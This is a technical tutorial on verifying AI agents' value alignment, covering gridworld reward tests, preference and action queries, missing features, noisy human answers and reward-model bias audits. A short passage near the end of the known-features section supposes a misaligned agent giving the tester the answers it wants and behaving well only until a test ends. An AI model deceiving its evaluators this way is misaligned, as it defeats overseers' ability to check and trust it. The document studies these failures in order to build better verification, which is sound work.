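Collecting more answers on the two lopsided pairs is an inefficient way to improve the prediction, because it takes about 1,600 answers to reduce the standard error to half the difference between 0.99 and 0.995. A hundred answers on the third pair would estimate its probability directly, with a standard error of about 0.05 or less. This is another reason to compare options that are fairly close in reward.

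## Testing alignment when the features are known

So far, people have answered the questions and the robot has learned from their answers. In an alignment test, the agent answers the questions, and a person checks whether its behaviour would be good according to her reward function. Suppose for now that she knows her reward function exactly and that her list of features is complete.

She could watch the agent at work. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a robotics dissertation, does this by checking that a physical robot's path closely matches the one a person demonstrated. But a close match on a few routes doesn't show what the robot will do elsewhere. She could also try to infer the agent's whole reward function and compare it with hers, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour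 doesn't determine its reward function.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) avoid this difficulty by asking only whether the agent's reward leads to good behaviour. They want a "driver's test" that a person can give to any agent, with as few questions as possible.

### What counts as aligned

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value V(s) is the total reward it can expect to collect from state s onwards, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Write V*(s) for the highest value that any policy could achieve under the human's reward. A policy is ε-aligned if, for every state s,

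V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

where the human's reward determines both values. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues illustrate the test with an agent on an island. The human's reward is +50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each cell of water. A version with six cells is small enough to work through by hand:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | land | land | goal |
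| Bottom row | water | water | water |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to leave the map. Each cell's reward counts for every step the agent spends there, including the first, and the episode ends at the goal. Rewards are not discounted, to keep the numbers simple.

The best policy is to move up out of the water and then walk right to the goal. Another agent walks right along the bottom row and moves up only at the end. From either land cell, it walks right and loses nothing. From the middle water cell, it collects −50 − 50 + 50 = −50, while the best policy collects −50 − 1 + 50 = −1, so it loses 49. From the left water cell, it loses 98. The agent is therefore ε-aligned only if ε is at least 98, even though it behaves perfectly on land. The definition is strict because it covers every state, including those the agent may rarely visit.

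The test also assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it always picks an action that maximises its expected total reward under its own reward function. If several actions tie for best, it may pick any of them or choose among them at random.

### Why sharing an optimal policy isn't enough

An agent can be misaligned even if the human's best policy is optimal under the agent's reward. For example, if the agent's reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so staying in the water forever is optimal for the agent too.

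The condition must instead be that every policy optimal for the agent is also optimal for the human. A rational agent can then pick any of its optimal policies without making the human worse off.

Earlier work had mostly studied the weaker condition. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this set to find the shortest demonstrations that teach a task. They recognise that constant rewards are a problem, but claim that any other linear reward in the set leads to no loss. The island is a counterexample. If the agent gives the goal +50 and both land and water −1, its reward isn't constant, and the human's best policy is still optimal for it. But from the middle water cell, the route through more water is equally good under the agent's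 reward, and taking it gives the human 49 less reward.

### Deriving the aligned reward polytope

Suppose both rewards are linear in the same features, with weights w for the human and w′ for the agent. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected total of each feature when an agent takes action a in state s and then follows the human's best policy. That plan is worth w′·Φ(s, a) under the agent's reward.

Now take an action a that is optimal for the human in state s, and an action b that isn't. The test requires

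w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

The agent must strictly prefer an action that is optimal for the human to a suboptimal one, assuming that it follows the human's policy afterwards. This gives one inequality for each state and each pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action. The weights that satisfy all of these inequalities form the aligned reward polytope. The zero reward is outside it because the inequalities are strict.

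To see why the inequalities are sufficient, suppose first that the human has a single best action in every state. If w′ satisfies all the inequalities, changing any one action in the human's policy lowers the agent's total reward. By a standard result for such problems, a policy is optimal if no change of a single action can improve it, so the human's policy is optimal for the agent. The values in the inequalities are therefore the agent's optimal values, and every other action is strictly worse by the agent's reward. A rational agent never takes a strictly worse action, so it must follow the human's policy.

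The test is more complicated when several policies are optimal for the human. For example, a room might have two exits that are equally good for the human, while the agent greatly prefers the second. If the tester computes the feature totals using only the first exit, they understate how much the agent values entering the room. The agent could then satisfy every inequality and still go in when the human would rather it stayed out. To rule this out, the tester can write the inequalities for each of the human's optimal policies, including those that use the second exit.

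When actions tie, an aligned agent can also violate an inequality. Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ are equally good for the human and action b is worse, while the agent prefers a₁, then b, then a₂. The agent will always take a₁, so it is aligned, but it violates the requirement to prefer a₂ to b. Membership in the polytope is therefore sufficient for alignment but not always necessary.

### Removing redundant inequalities

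The agent's weights on goal, land and water are g, l and u. The agent can act in five states of the six-cell island, and each state has one best action and three worse ones, so there are 15 inequalities. In the middle land cell, for example, moving right gives a total of l + g, while trying to move up off the map and then going to the goal gives 2l + g. The agent must prefer moving right, so l < 0.

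Many of the other inequalities repeat the same condition:

| Condition on the agent's weights | How many times it appears |
|---|---|
| l < 0 | 4 |
| u < 0 | 5 |
| l + u < 0 | 4 |
| u < l | 2 |

If land is worse than nothing (l < 0) and water is worse than land (u < l), the other two conditions follow.

On a larger map, a computer can remove redundant inequalities by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. For each inequality in turn, it searches for weights that violate that inequality while satisfying all the others. If no such weights exist, the inequality is redundant, and the tester drops it before moving on to the next. Brown and Niekum had used this step to shorten their demonstrations. The step matters more as maps grow, since a nine-by-nine grid with four actions can produce over 240 inequalities.

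The goal's weight drops out of the conditions because every path being compared ends at the goal and rewards are not discounted. With γ = 0.9, the first condition becomes l < 0.1g, because delaying the goal now reduces its value. The agent could then give land a small positive weight and still be aligned, as long as it gave the goal a much larger one.

### Four kinds of question

The number of questions the tester needs depends on what the agent can reveal. The most direct question is to ask the agent for its weights. One such question is enough, because the tester can then check every inequality herself.

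Checking only whether the weights are close to the human's can give the wrong answer. Without discounting, an agent with weights of 50, +0.1 and −50 for goal, land and water is misaligned, because it earns more reward by staying on land forever than by reaching the goal. Yet its weight vector is less than one degree from the human's. Weights of 1, −1 and −2 are about 29 degrees away, but they satisfy both conditions and lead to perfect behaviour on this map.

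If the agent can report only the reward of a particular state, each answer gives one linear equation for w′. With k features, the tester can solve for the weights by asking about at most k states whose feature vectors are linearly independent. The island has three features, so she asks about one goal cell, one land cell and one water cell.

The agent may instead report values, meaning the total reward it expects from a state or from taking a particular action there. Rewards follow by subtraction:

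R′(s) = Q′(s, a) − γ × (expected V′ of the next state)

Here Q′(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s, and V′ is the total it expects from a state onwards. If every action has only one possible result, two answers determine one reward, so 2k questions are enough. If an action can lead to several states, the tester needs the value of each. One answer can also help determine more than one reward. On the island, three answers are enough because the goal's value gives the goal's reward directly and also helps determine the rewards of land and water.

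The last kind of question asks which of two trajectories the agent prefers. Each answer gives a strict inequality on w′, so the tester can use one question for each remaining inequality if she can find two trajectories with the right difference in features. Finding them is simple when actions have deterministic results. Otherwise, an inequality compares averages over many possible trajectories, and a single pair may not match it.

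| What the agent reveals | Questions needed | On the six-cell island |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards of states | At most k | 3 |
| Values, when actions have certain results | At most 2k | 3 |
| Preferences between trajectories | One for each remaining inequality | 2 |

Two preference questions are enough to test alignment in the island example from *Value Alignment Verification*, and the same two work here. The first checks whether the agent would rather go to the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and the second checks whether it would rather visit ordinary cells than water.

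For the first question, the agent starts in the middle land cell. One trajectory goes straight to the goal, for a human reward of 49. The other steps left and back before going to the goal, for a reward of 47. The second trajectory visits two more land cells, so an agent that prefers the direct route must have l < 0.

For the second, it starts in the middle water cell. One trajectory goes up onto land and then to the goal, for a reward of −1. The other goes right through another water cell and then up to the goal, for a reward of −50. Preferring the first trajectory means that u < l. An agent that answers both questions correctly is exactly aligned on this map, although the tester still doesn't know its weights, which could be −1 and −2, or −1 and −5,000.

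The agent must be able to answer that it has no preference. Otherwise, the zero-reward agent, which is indifferent on both questions, would have to guess and pass one time in four.

A rational agent doesn't make mistakes, unlike the people who answered comparisons in earlier sections. The tester can therefore treat each answer as a strict inequality and needs to ask each question only once.

The number of preference questions isn't limited by the number of features, however. With two features, at most two inequalities can remain, but with three or more there can be far more inequalities than features. If the agent can report rewards, asking for them may then take fewer questions.

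Passing the test also shows alignment only on the map that produced the inequalities. On the six-cell island, the dry route never takes longer than the wet one. On another island, the agent might have to choose between wading through one water cell and walking round it over five land cells. The agent with weights of −1 and −2 would wade, since 2 is less than 5, but the human would much prefer it to walk. Brown, Schneider and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can cover infinitely many environments.

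### When the agent only shows its actions

Many agents can't report a reward, a value or a preference. If the agent is a neural network that maps camera images to motor commands, for example, the tester may only be able to put it in a state and see what it does. Each question then produces one action, sampled from the agent's policy.

No finite number of these questions can guarantee exact alignment. Suppose that in some state a good action and a bad one tie under the agent's reward. A rational agent may mix them in any proportion, so it could take the bad action one time in a thousand. A tester who samples a hundred actions in that state would then have a 90% chance of seeing only good ones. However many questions she asks, a misaligned agent could take the bad action rarely enough that it would almost certainly pass.

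The tester can still get a statistical guarantee. If the agent takes the good action 299 times in a row, she can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that it takes a bad action more than 1% of the time in that state. She would have to repeat this in every state. If she knew that the agent always took the same action in the same state, one question per state would be enough, or five for the small island. But even that is impractical for a large map and impossible for a continuous one.

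Brown, Schneider and colleagues therefore propose three heuristics for choosing a few states to ask about. In each, the agent passes if its action in every chosen state is optimal for the human. An aligned rational agent always passes, so the only possible error is to pass a misaligned one.

The first heuristic comes from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), which studied how people decide whether to trust a policy. A state is critical if the choice of action matters a lot there. The tester asks about every state where the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all the actions by more than some threshold. In the study, 72 participants saw sets of critical states, and some sets left out important states, included unimportant ones or showed a wrong action. For example, one set for the video game Pong left out states in which the paddle must move up immediately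 to hit the ball. The researchers predicted that people who saw a flawed set would trust the policy less and would take control in similar states.

The second heuristic uses Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm. It generates demonstrations of the human's best policy and works out which inequalities each one would reveal. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that reveals the most new inequalities, until it has covered all the non-redundant ones. The tester asks the agent what it would do in each state along the chosen demonstrations.

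The third uses the aligned reward polytope directly. The tester removes the redundant inequalities, then asks for an action in each state that produced one of the remaining inequalities. The action gives only indirect evidence about whether the inequality holds, whereas the preference question it replaces would settle it.

### Comparing the heuristics in gridworlds

Brown, Schneider and colleagues analysed such tests in a wide range of gridworlds. The six-cell island is small enough that we can see exactly how the tests can fail.

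The gap between the best action and the average is about 13 in the two land cells and between 37 and 38 in the three water cells. With a threshold of 20, the critical-state test includes only the water cells. The teaching algorithm can cover both remaining inequalities with one demonstration, from the middle water cell up to the middle land cell and then to the goal, so the tester asks about those two cells. The polytope heuristic can use the same two cells. The table shows how often three agents, each with a goal weight of 50, would pass if they choose among tied actions with equal probability.

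| Agent's weights for land and water | Aligned? | Two preference questions | Actions in two cells | Actions in three critical cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −2 | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0 and −50 | No | Fails | Passes 1 time in 3 | Always passes |
| −1 and −1 | No | Fails | Passes 1 time in 2 | Passes 1 time in 4 |

The second agent hates water but doesn't mind wasting time on land. The critical-state test includes no land cells, so repeating it wouldn't help. A threshold of 10 would add them, but the tester would then have to ask about every cell. This agent's failure is fairly mild. It takes six steps on average to make the one-step trip to the goal, but it never loses more than 7 from any starting cell, while the third agent can lose about 37. A large gap between actions identifies the states where a mistake would lose a lot, so the critical-state test may be more useful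 for finding severe failures than for verifying exact alignment.

Repeating the questions does help with the two-cell tests. If the tester asks ten times in each cell, the second agent passes about once in 59,000 attempts, and the third about once in a thousand. These odds assume the agents choose evenly among tied actions, which they need not do.

Brown and Niekum's experiments give an idea of how many states might be needed on a larger map. They compared their method on 20 random nine-by-nine gridworlds with eight features against an earlier one that picks demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of possible rewards. A learner then inferred a reward from the chosen state-action pairs.

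| Method | State-action pairs | States where the learner acted wrongly | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Teaching algorithm | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 |

About 17 well-chosen states out of 81 were enough to teach the policy almost perfectly. The volume method used fewer because it stopped too early. If two actions are both optimal in a state and the teacher demonstrates both, the remaining rewards lie on a flat surface with zero volume, even if a lot of uncertainty remains.

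These figures are about teaching, where the learner assumes that its teacher is optimal. A tester can't assume that about the agent, so a test with the same states could do worse. Still, the results suggest that a small share of the states can contain most of the information about a policy.

### What the guarantee assumes

The exact results hold only if the human's and the agent's rewards are linear in the same features and the tester knows those features. If the agent also wants to save its battery, its reward has a weight that the inequalities don't include, so it may give both right answers and still take a wet shortcut. The tester must also know how actions change the state and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

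She also needs the human's reward function, since it determines which actions count as optimal. In practice, she might have to estimate it from comparisons, with the errors described in earlier sections. *Value Alignment Verification* also considers people who can't state their reward function. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives guarantees over a population of requirements, without assuming a single true reward. But those guarantees don't show whether the population faithfully represents what people want.

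The agent must also be rational. Suppose it has the same weights as the human but plans only one step ahead. It will pass a test of its weights, but from the left land cell the goal is more than one step away, so the agent has no reason to walk towards it. Action questions could catch this mistake, since they test the agent's planning as well as its reward.

Finally, the agent must answer truthfully. A misaligned agent that knows what the tester wants to hear can report weights of 50, −1 and −50, or say it prefers the dry route when asked and take the wet one later. Actions are harder to fake than statements, but an agent that recognises the test can still behave well until it is over.

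## Testing alignment when features are missing and answers are noisy

The tests in the previous section need the person's exact reward function and a complete list of features. Usually the tester has only the person's choices, which contain mistakes and may depend on a feature that isn't on the list. Mistakes are the easier problem, because a tester can reduce their effect by collecting more answers.

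### How one mistake spoils a test

An agent has to satisfy every inequality to pass. Suppose the tester builds 20 inequalities from 20 choices, and each choice is correct with 95% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one inequality is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one is false, even an agent with exactly the person's reward would fail, because it would disagree with the choice she made by mistake.

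A mistake can also let a bad agent pass. If the person accidentally picks the wet route when she writes the answer key for the six-cell island, an agent that prefers water can pass the test, and every agent that avoids water will fail.

Shortening the test by removing redundant questions raises the share of false inequalities. True inequalities often imply other true ones, making those redundant, but they can never imply a false one, because the person's real reward satisfies every true inequality and violates every false one. If five of 100 choices are mistakes and the tester removes redundant questions until six remain, at least one of the six remaining answers must be a mistake.

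### From choices to a test

*Value Alignment Verification* describes a procedure for people who can't state their reward function. It has four steps:

1. The person compares pairs of trajectories, and the tester computes a posterior over her reward weights.
2. The tester removes duplicate questions.
3. The tester estimates the value gap of each question and drops those with a gap below ε.
4. The tester removes redundant questions by linear programming.

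The value gap in step 3 is ŵ·(Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)), where ŵ is the average of the posterior weights. A slightly misaligned agent may disagree with the person about two trajectories of nearly equal value, and dropping such questions lets it pass the test.

This step also removes many mistaken answers. Suppose the cup's owner compares path A with path B, and the posterior average is close to her true weights of −1 on time and +2 on clearance. If she picks B by accident, the estimated gap is about −1, so the tester drops the question even when ε is zero.

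But she may have picked B because A crosses her laptop, which isn't on the tester's list. The estimated gap is still −1, and the tester discards the evidence that the laptop matters. If clearance and crossing the laptop always occur together in the data, the posterior favours the table edge, and her choices agree with it. The tester then keeps the questions, and the test rewards agents for steering towards the edge.

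The researchers also tried a stricter filter, which keeps a question only if the gap probably exceeds ε, and got similar results. (They print the cut-off probability as δ, but their stated guarantee needs 1 − δ.)

Another reason the questions can be too strict is that people often compare two bad trajectories in step 1. A rational agent would take neither, so its ranking of them may not affect its behaviour, but the agent fails the test if its ranking differs from the person's. The researchers also tried generating new questions and answering them with the posterior average, but the resulting tests were so strict that almost no reward function passed.

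### When repeating a question helps

If a person gives the right answer 80% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. But in a test of 20 such questions, the chance that at least one majority is wrong is about 70%. Reducing this to about 5% takes 17 answers per question, or 340 in total.

These figures assume that her mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that half of them come from misreading a pair in the same way every time, for example because the camera angle hides the water. She then always gets 10% of the questions wrong and makes occasional slips on the rest. The majority of five answers is right 89% of the time, and repeating the questions more often cannot raise this above 90%. Other judges might not misread the same pairs, but language models used as judges may well share each other's misreadings. *BiasScope* (2026) presents an automated search for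 unknown biases in such models, in which a second model analyzes the judge's explanations of its misjudgments.

The procedure in *Value Alignment Verification* has no majority vote. Step 2 deletes repeated questions, but only after they have shaped the posterior. If the person picks A over B four times and B over A once, the two choices give opposite inequalities, so step 2 keeps one copy of each. Step 3 then drops at least one of them, and the posterior average will usually favor the majority choice.

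### Results from a driving simulation

The researchers tested the procedure in a driving simulation, where each question shows two possible trajectories of a car near another car. They first used a simulated person with a known reward function. The tests contained questions from her first 10, 25, 50 or 100 choices, and ε ranged from 0 to 5. The researchers drew the tested agents' reward weights at random around hers and adjusted the spread so that about half of the agents were aligned.

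The best tests classified every agent correctly. Accuracy rose with the number of choices but improved very little beyond 50. One perfect test needed only six of 100 questions.

However, the researchers counted an agent as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the relevant questions from a pool of more than 1,000, and the test questions came from the same pool. The results therefore show that a short questionnaire can predict the result of a long one, but not that the agents that pass would drive well. Every agent's reward was also linear in the listed features, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a feature is missing.

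A pilot study with real people reached 72% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence because the researchers were the judges. To decide which agents were aligned, they computed each agent's best trajectory and checked whether it looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", since an agent that drives sensibly on one trajectory may do something terrible in situations that trajectory never reaches. The 72% is also the highest accuracy over all values of ε. As ε increased, accuracy rose at first as the filter removed noisy questions, then fell beyond about 1 as more misaligned agents passed.

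### A flower bed that nobody listed

A constructed example shows how a missing feature affects a test. The island now has a seventh cell, a flower bed above the left land cell, and the person values each step on the flowers at −30. The tester has no feature for flowers, so she counts the flower bed as ordinary land, and the same two preference questions still seem to guarantee alignment.

An agent could share the person's weights of 50, −1 and −50 but value the flower bed at +10. It would rather go straight to the goal than wander over land, and it prefers the dry route to the wet one, so it passes both questions. Once released, it walks to the flowers and stays there forever, which gives the person −30 at every step.

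The less exact tests do better here. If the tester asks for an action in the middle land cell, the agent moves left towards the flowers and fails, because its action depends on its whole reward, including the parts the tester hasn't listed. But the action test isn't reliable either. If the agent discounts later rewards by 0.9 per step and values the flowers at only +4, it stays on the flowers when it starts there but walks to the goal from either land cell, so it passes the action test as well.

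The agent passed the preference test partly by luck. By the tester's features, a detour over the flower bed is just as bad as the detour over land in the first question, but the agent with a flower value of +10 would have preferred the flower bed detour and failed. A tester can check for this by asking several questions that look identical by her features. A rational agent whose reward is linear in those features must answer them all the same way, so a single contradiction proves that its reward depends on something else. The tester doesn't need the statistics that human answers require.

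The drawback is that at least one question has to include the flower bed. If the tester doesn't know which cell is special, she has to include every cell, and the test is no longer short. The check also misses an agent that treats flowers as ordinary land, because such an agent never contradicts itself. It will still trample the flowers on a map where the shortest route crosses them.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats alignment as a hidden hypothesis that determines an agent's behaviour after every possible history of interaction. The good agent and the flower-loving agent are two hypotheses that predict the same answers to both questions but different behaviour elsewhere. A feature list helps only by ruling out hypotheses in advance, and it can rule out the true one.

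### Three defences of the feature list

*Value Alignment Verification* acknowledges that its biggest assumption is that the reward is a linear function of features the person and the robot share. The paper defends this assumption in three ways.

They point out that the features can be arbitrarily complex and can come from a neural network, as in Bayesian REX. This answers the objection that real rewards aren't weighted sums of simple measurements. But the network may not have learned the right features, as Tien and colleagues found with the scratching task. The person and the agent must also share the features, and two networks trained on different data may not. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) argues that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. It shows formally that ignoring differences in concepts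 can lead to systematic errors about values, and proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together.

The researchers also note that robots can now detect when their features fail to explain human input and ask people to teach the missing ones. A later paper, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), argues that a robot should find out whether it lacks a feature or has learned one badly, because a badly learned feature only needs more data. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a method for distinguishing these two cases on a simulated robot arm.

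This is a good reply for a robot still learning from the person who will test it, but it is less convincing for a test meant for any agent, including one that somebody else trained. The flower-loving agent has a feature for flowers that the tester lacks. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) lists as future work methods that let people detect a robot's misaligned representation, and notes that watching a robot's behaviour rarely reveals why it failed. The tester could check her own list of features by running a lack-of-fit test on the person's choices. That might reveal that the person cares about flowers, but it can't reveal something that only the agent cares about.

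Finally, the researchers argue that an imperfect list can still be useful if a weighted sum of its features approximates the person's reward. One of their own results shows how close the approximation must be. If two reward functions never differ by more than η in any state, an agent that is optimal for one loses at most 2η/(1 − γ) under the other, where γ is the discount factor. A test that treats flowers as ordinary land is wrong by 29 in one cell. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 580, so it is useless on an island where the goal is worth 50. An approximation with small errors everywhere would be fine, but a missing feature often produces a large error in a few places. The researchers cite their pilot study as evidence that approximation might work, but the study is too weak to establish this.

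### Testing without a feature list

*Value Alignment Verification* also contains a theorem that needs no features. According to the theorem, two test environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and the same human reward, even if the actions, transitions, starting states and discount factors differ.

The tester first rescales the person's reward so that the worst state has value 0 and the best has value 1. In every other state s, she lets the agent either stay in s forever or gamble. The gamble sends the agent to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise, and it stays where it lands. A rational agent should gamble if α is higher than its own rescaled value for s, and stay if α is lower.

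In one environment, the tester sets α a small margin η below the person's value for each state, and the agent must always stay. In the other, she sets α η above the person's value, and the agent must always gamble. (α is a probability, so she keeps it between 0 and 1.) An agent that does both has a value within η of the person's in every state.

On the enlarged island, the goal is worth 50 to the person and water is worth −50, so the rescaled values are 1 for the goal, 0.49 for land, 0.20 for the flower bed and 0 for water. This example uses a margin of 0.05. In the second environment, the flower bed offers a 25% chance of the goal and a 75% chance of water. The person would take this gamble, since 0.25 is more than 0.20. The agent's rescaled value for the flower bed is 0.60, so it stays and fails the test.

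The test catches the agent because the tester assigned a value to every state, including the flower bed. These values replace a feature list, but they are much harder to provide. She must also be able to build two environments in which any state can lead to the best and worst states, and she needs the agent's whole policy in each. The "two queries" in the theorem are therefore two complete policies, or ten actions on the seven-cell island. An earlier result by Amin and Singh needs a number of policies that grows with the logarithm of the number of states, but it recovers the agent's reward instead of only judging whether that reward is aligned.

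The theorem claims slightly too much about discount factors. The proof sets the margin to

η = ε(1 − γ)/2

which contains a single discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the margin is 0.05. Suppose the person values two states at 0.50 and 0.42, and the agent values them at 0.46 and 0.465. Both errors are below 0.05, so the agent passes. Now put it in an environment where it must choose one of the two states and stay there. It picks the worse one and loses 0.08 per step. The discounted loss is 0.72 when γ is 0.9, which is within the limit. When γ is 0.99, the loss is 7.9.

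A tester can fix this by computing the margin from the largest discount factor she wants to cover. If the discount factors can be arbitrarily close to 1, the margin shrinks to zero, so no fixed margin works. Alternatively, she can state ε as a share of the largest possible loss, which is 1/(1 − γ) on the rescaled reward. A margin of 0.05 then guarantees a loss of at most 10% of that maximum for any discount factor.

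The proof also divides by the range of the agent's reward, which is zero if the agent values every state equally. Such an agent is indifferent to every gamble, so it may stay throughout one environment and gamble throughout the other. It would then pass the test, even though it could do anything in other environments. The theorem needs to exclude this agent, just as the preference test had to allow "no preference" as an answer.

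### Auditing a reward model against named features

Nobody can assign a value to every possible answer from a language model, so auditors have gone back to lists of features. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined a small open-source reward model and 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers from its training data. GPT-4 labelled each text for 19 features. The training was meant to teach the model to reward two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model might learn to reward the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, by accident.

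The researchers then ran a regression:

reward = a constant for each prompt + Σ βₜ × (1 if the text has feature t, otherwise 0) + error

The coefficient βₜ estimates how many points the model adds for feature t when the other named features stay the same. They ran the regression on this model and on an earlier one that hadn't been trained on the comparisons. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in this one, and the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the training seems to have had roughly the intended effect.

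Nevertheless, the trained model disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs. On 8% of pairs, the earlier model agreed with the human but the trained model did not. The table also shows how often GPT-4's labels favoured the human's choice.

| Reward model agrees with the human | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after | 26% | 74% |
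| Only before | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

The 26% doesn't measure misalignment, because even a perfect reward model would disagree with a noisy judge whenever the judge made a mistake, and errors in a quarter of such comparisons would not be unusual. The last row also suggests that many of the human choices were mistakes, since GPT-4 usually sided with the reward model where the model persistently disagreed with the human. But the two models might instead share a bias, and we can't determine from these data which explanation is right.

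Helpfulness and harmlessness also don't explain most of the choices. GPT-4 gave both texts the same labels for these two features in 73% of pairs. In some of those pairs the texts were nearly indistinguishable, but in others people may have chosen based on features that nobody had named.

In a further test, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different tone without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell three points, to 71%. Changes in sentiment were the only significant cause. When the preferred text became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 12 to 13%.

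The researchers acknowledge that they have no systematic way to find the accidental features, and that some labels change when a different language model assigns them. Their audit therefore has the same weakness as the island test, because a feature that nobody names gets no coefficient. The check for contradictions still works here. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so if two answers to a prompt have identical labels but very different scores, the labels must omit some difference between the answers, even if it is only one of degree.

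Newer models have many of the same faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models are still biased with respect to length, flattery and overconfidence, and also toward the styles of particular language models. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models with a fixed set of changes to the text and found that their weaknesses varied widely.

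### Searching for features that nobody named

Several recent methods try to find the missing features. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose possible biases and refine them over many rounds. They found that a leading open reward model often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content. An auditor listing features to test would be unlikely to include redundant spacing.

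*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. It tests each explanation by rewriting both answers. If the explanation is "breaks the process into steps", adding steps to the losing answer should raise its score, and removing them from the winning answer should lower that one's. Explanations that pass both checks serve as good examples in training. The table shows how often explanations of new pairs passed both.

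| Reward model | Choosing from a fixed list | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

If each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, an explanation would pass both checks a quarter of the time. The fixed list of named features did no better than that. But more than half of RewardExplainer's explanations also failed, and some of its improvement may come from learning to propose changes that are easy to make by rewriting.

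He and colleagues used the explanations to find six suspicious preferences in RM-Mistral, including padding, confident wording and precise-sounding uncertainty. They retrained the model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70% to 79%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76%, so the features accounted for only part of the gain.

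These methods find only features that the reward model uses, so they miss any that people care about but the model ignores, such as flowers that an agent treats as ordinary land. Finding those features requires searching the human choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) do this with sparse autoencoders on seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They found, for example, that users of one popular comparison site tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. An auditor could compare the features that explain people's choices with those that explain the reward model's scores and investigate any that appear in only one of the two sets.

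*UNMASK* (2026) looks for simple features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in the RewardBench 2 tests. It found strong ones, such as length, formatting and apologetic refusals, in most categories. In the category about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. This could mean that no distinguishing feature exists there, or that one exists but the method could not express it.

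One way to find out how much a search misses is to plant a feature and check whether the search finds it. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* does this with artificial biases. A tester could do the same for agents by training some to have a hidden preference for flowers and counting how many pass her test. The result would still depend on whether the planted features are as hard to find as the real ones.
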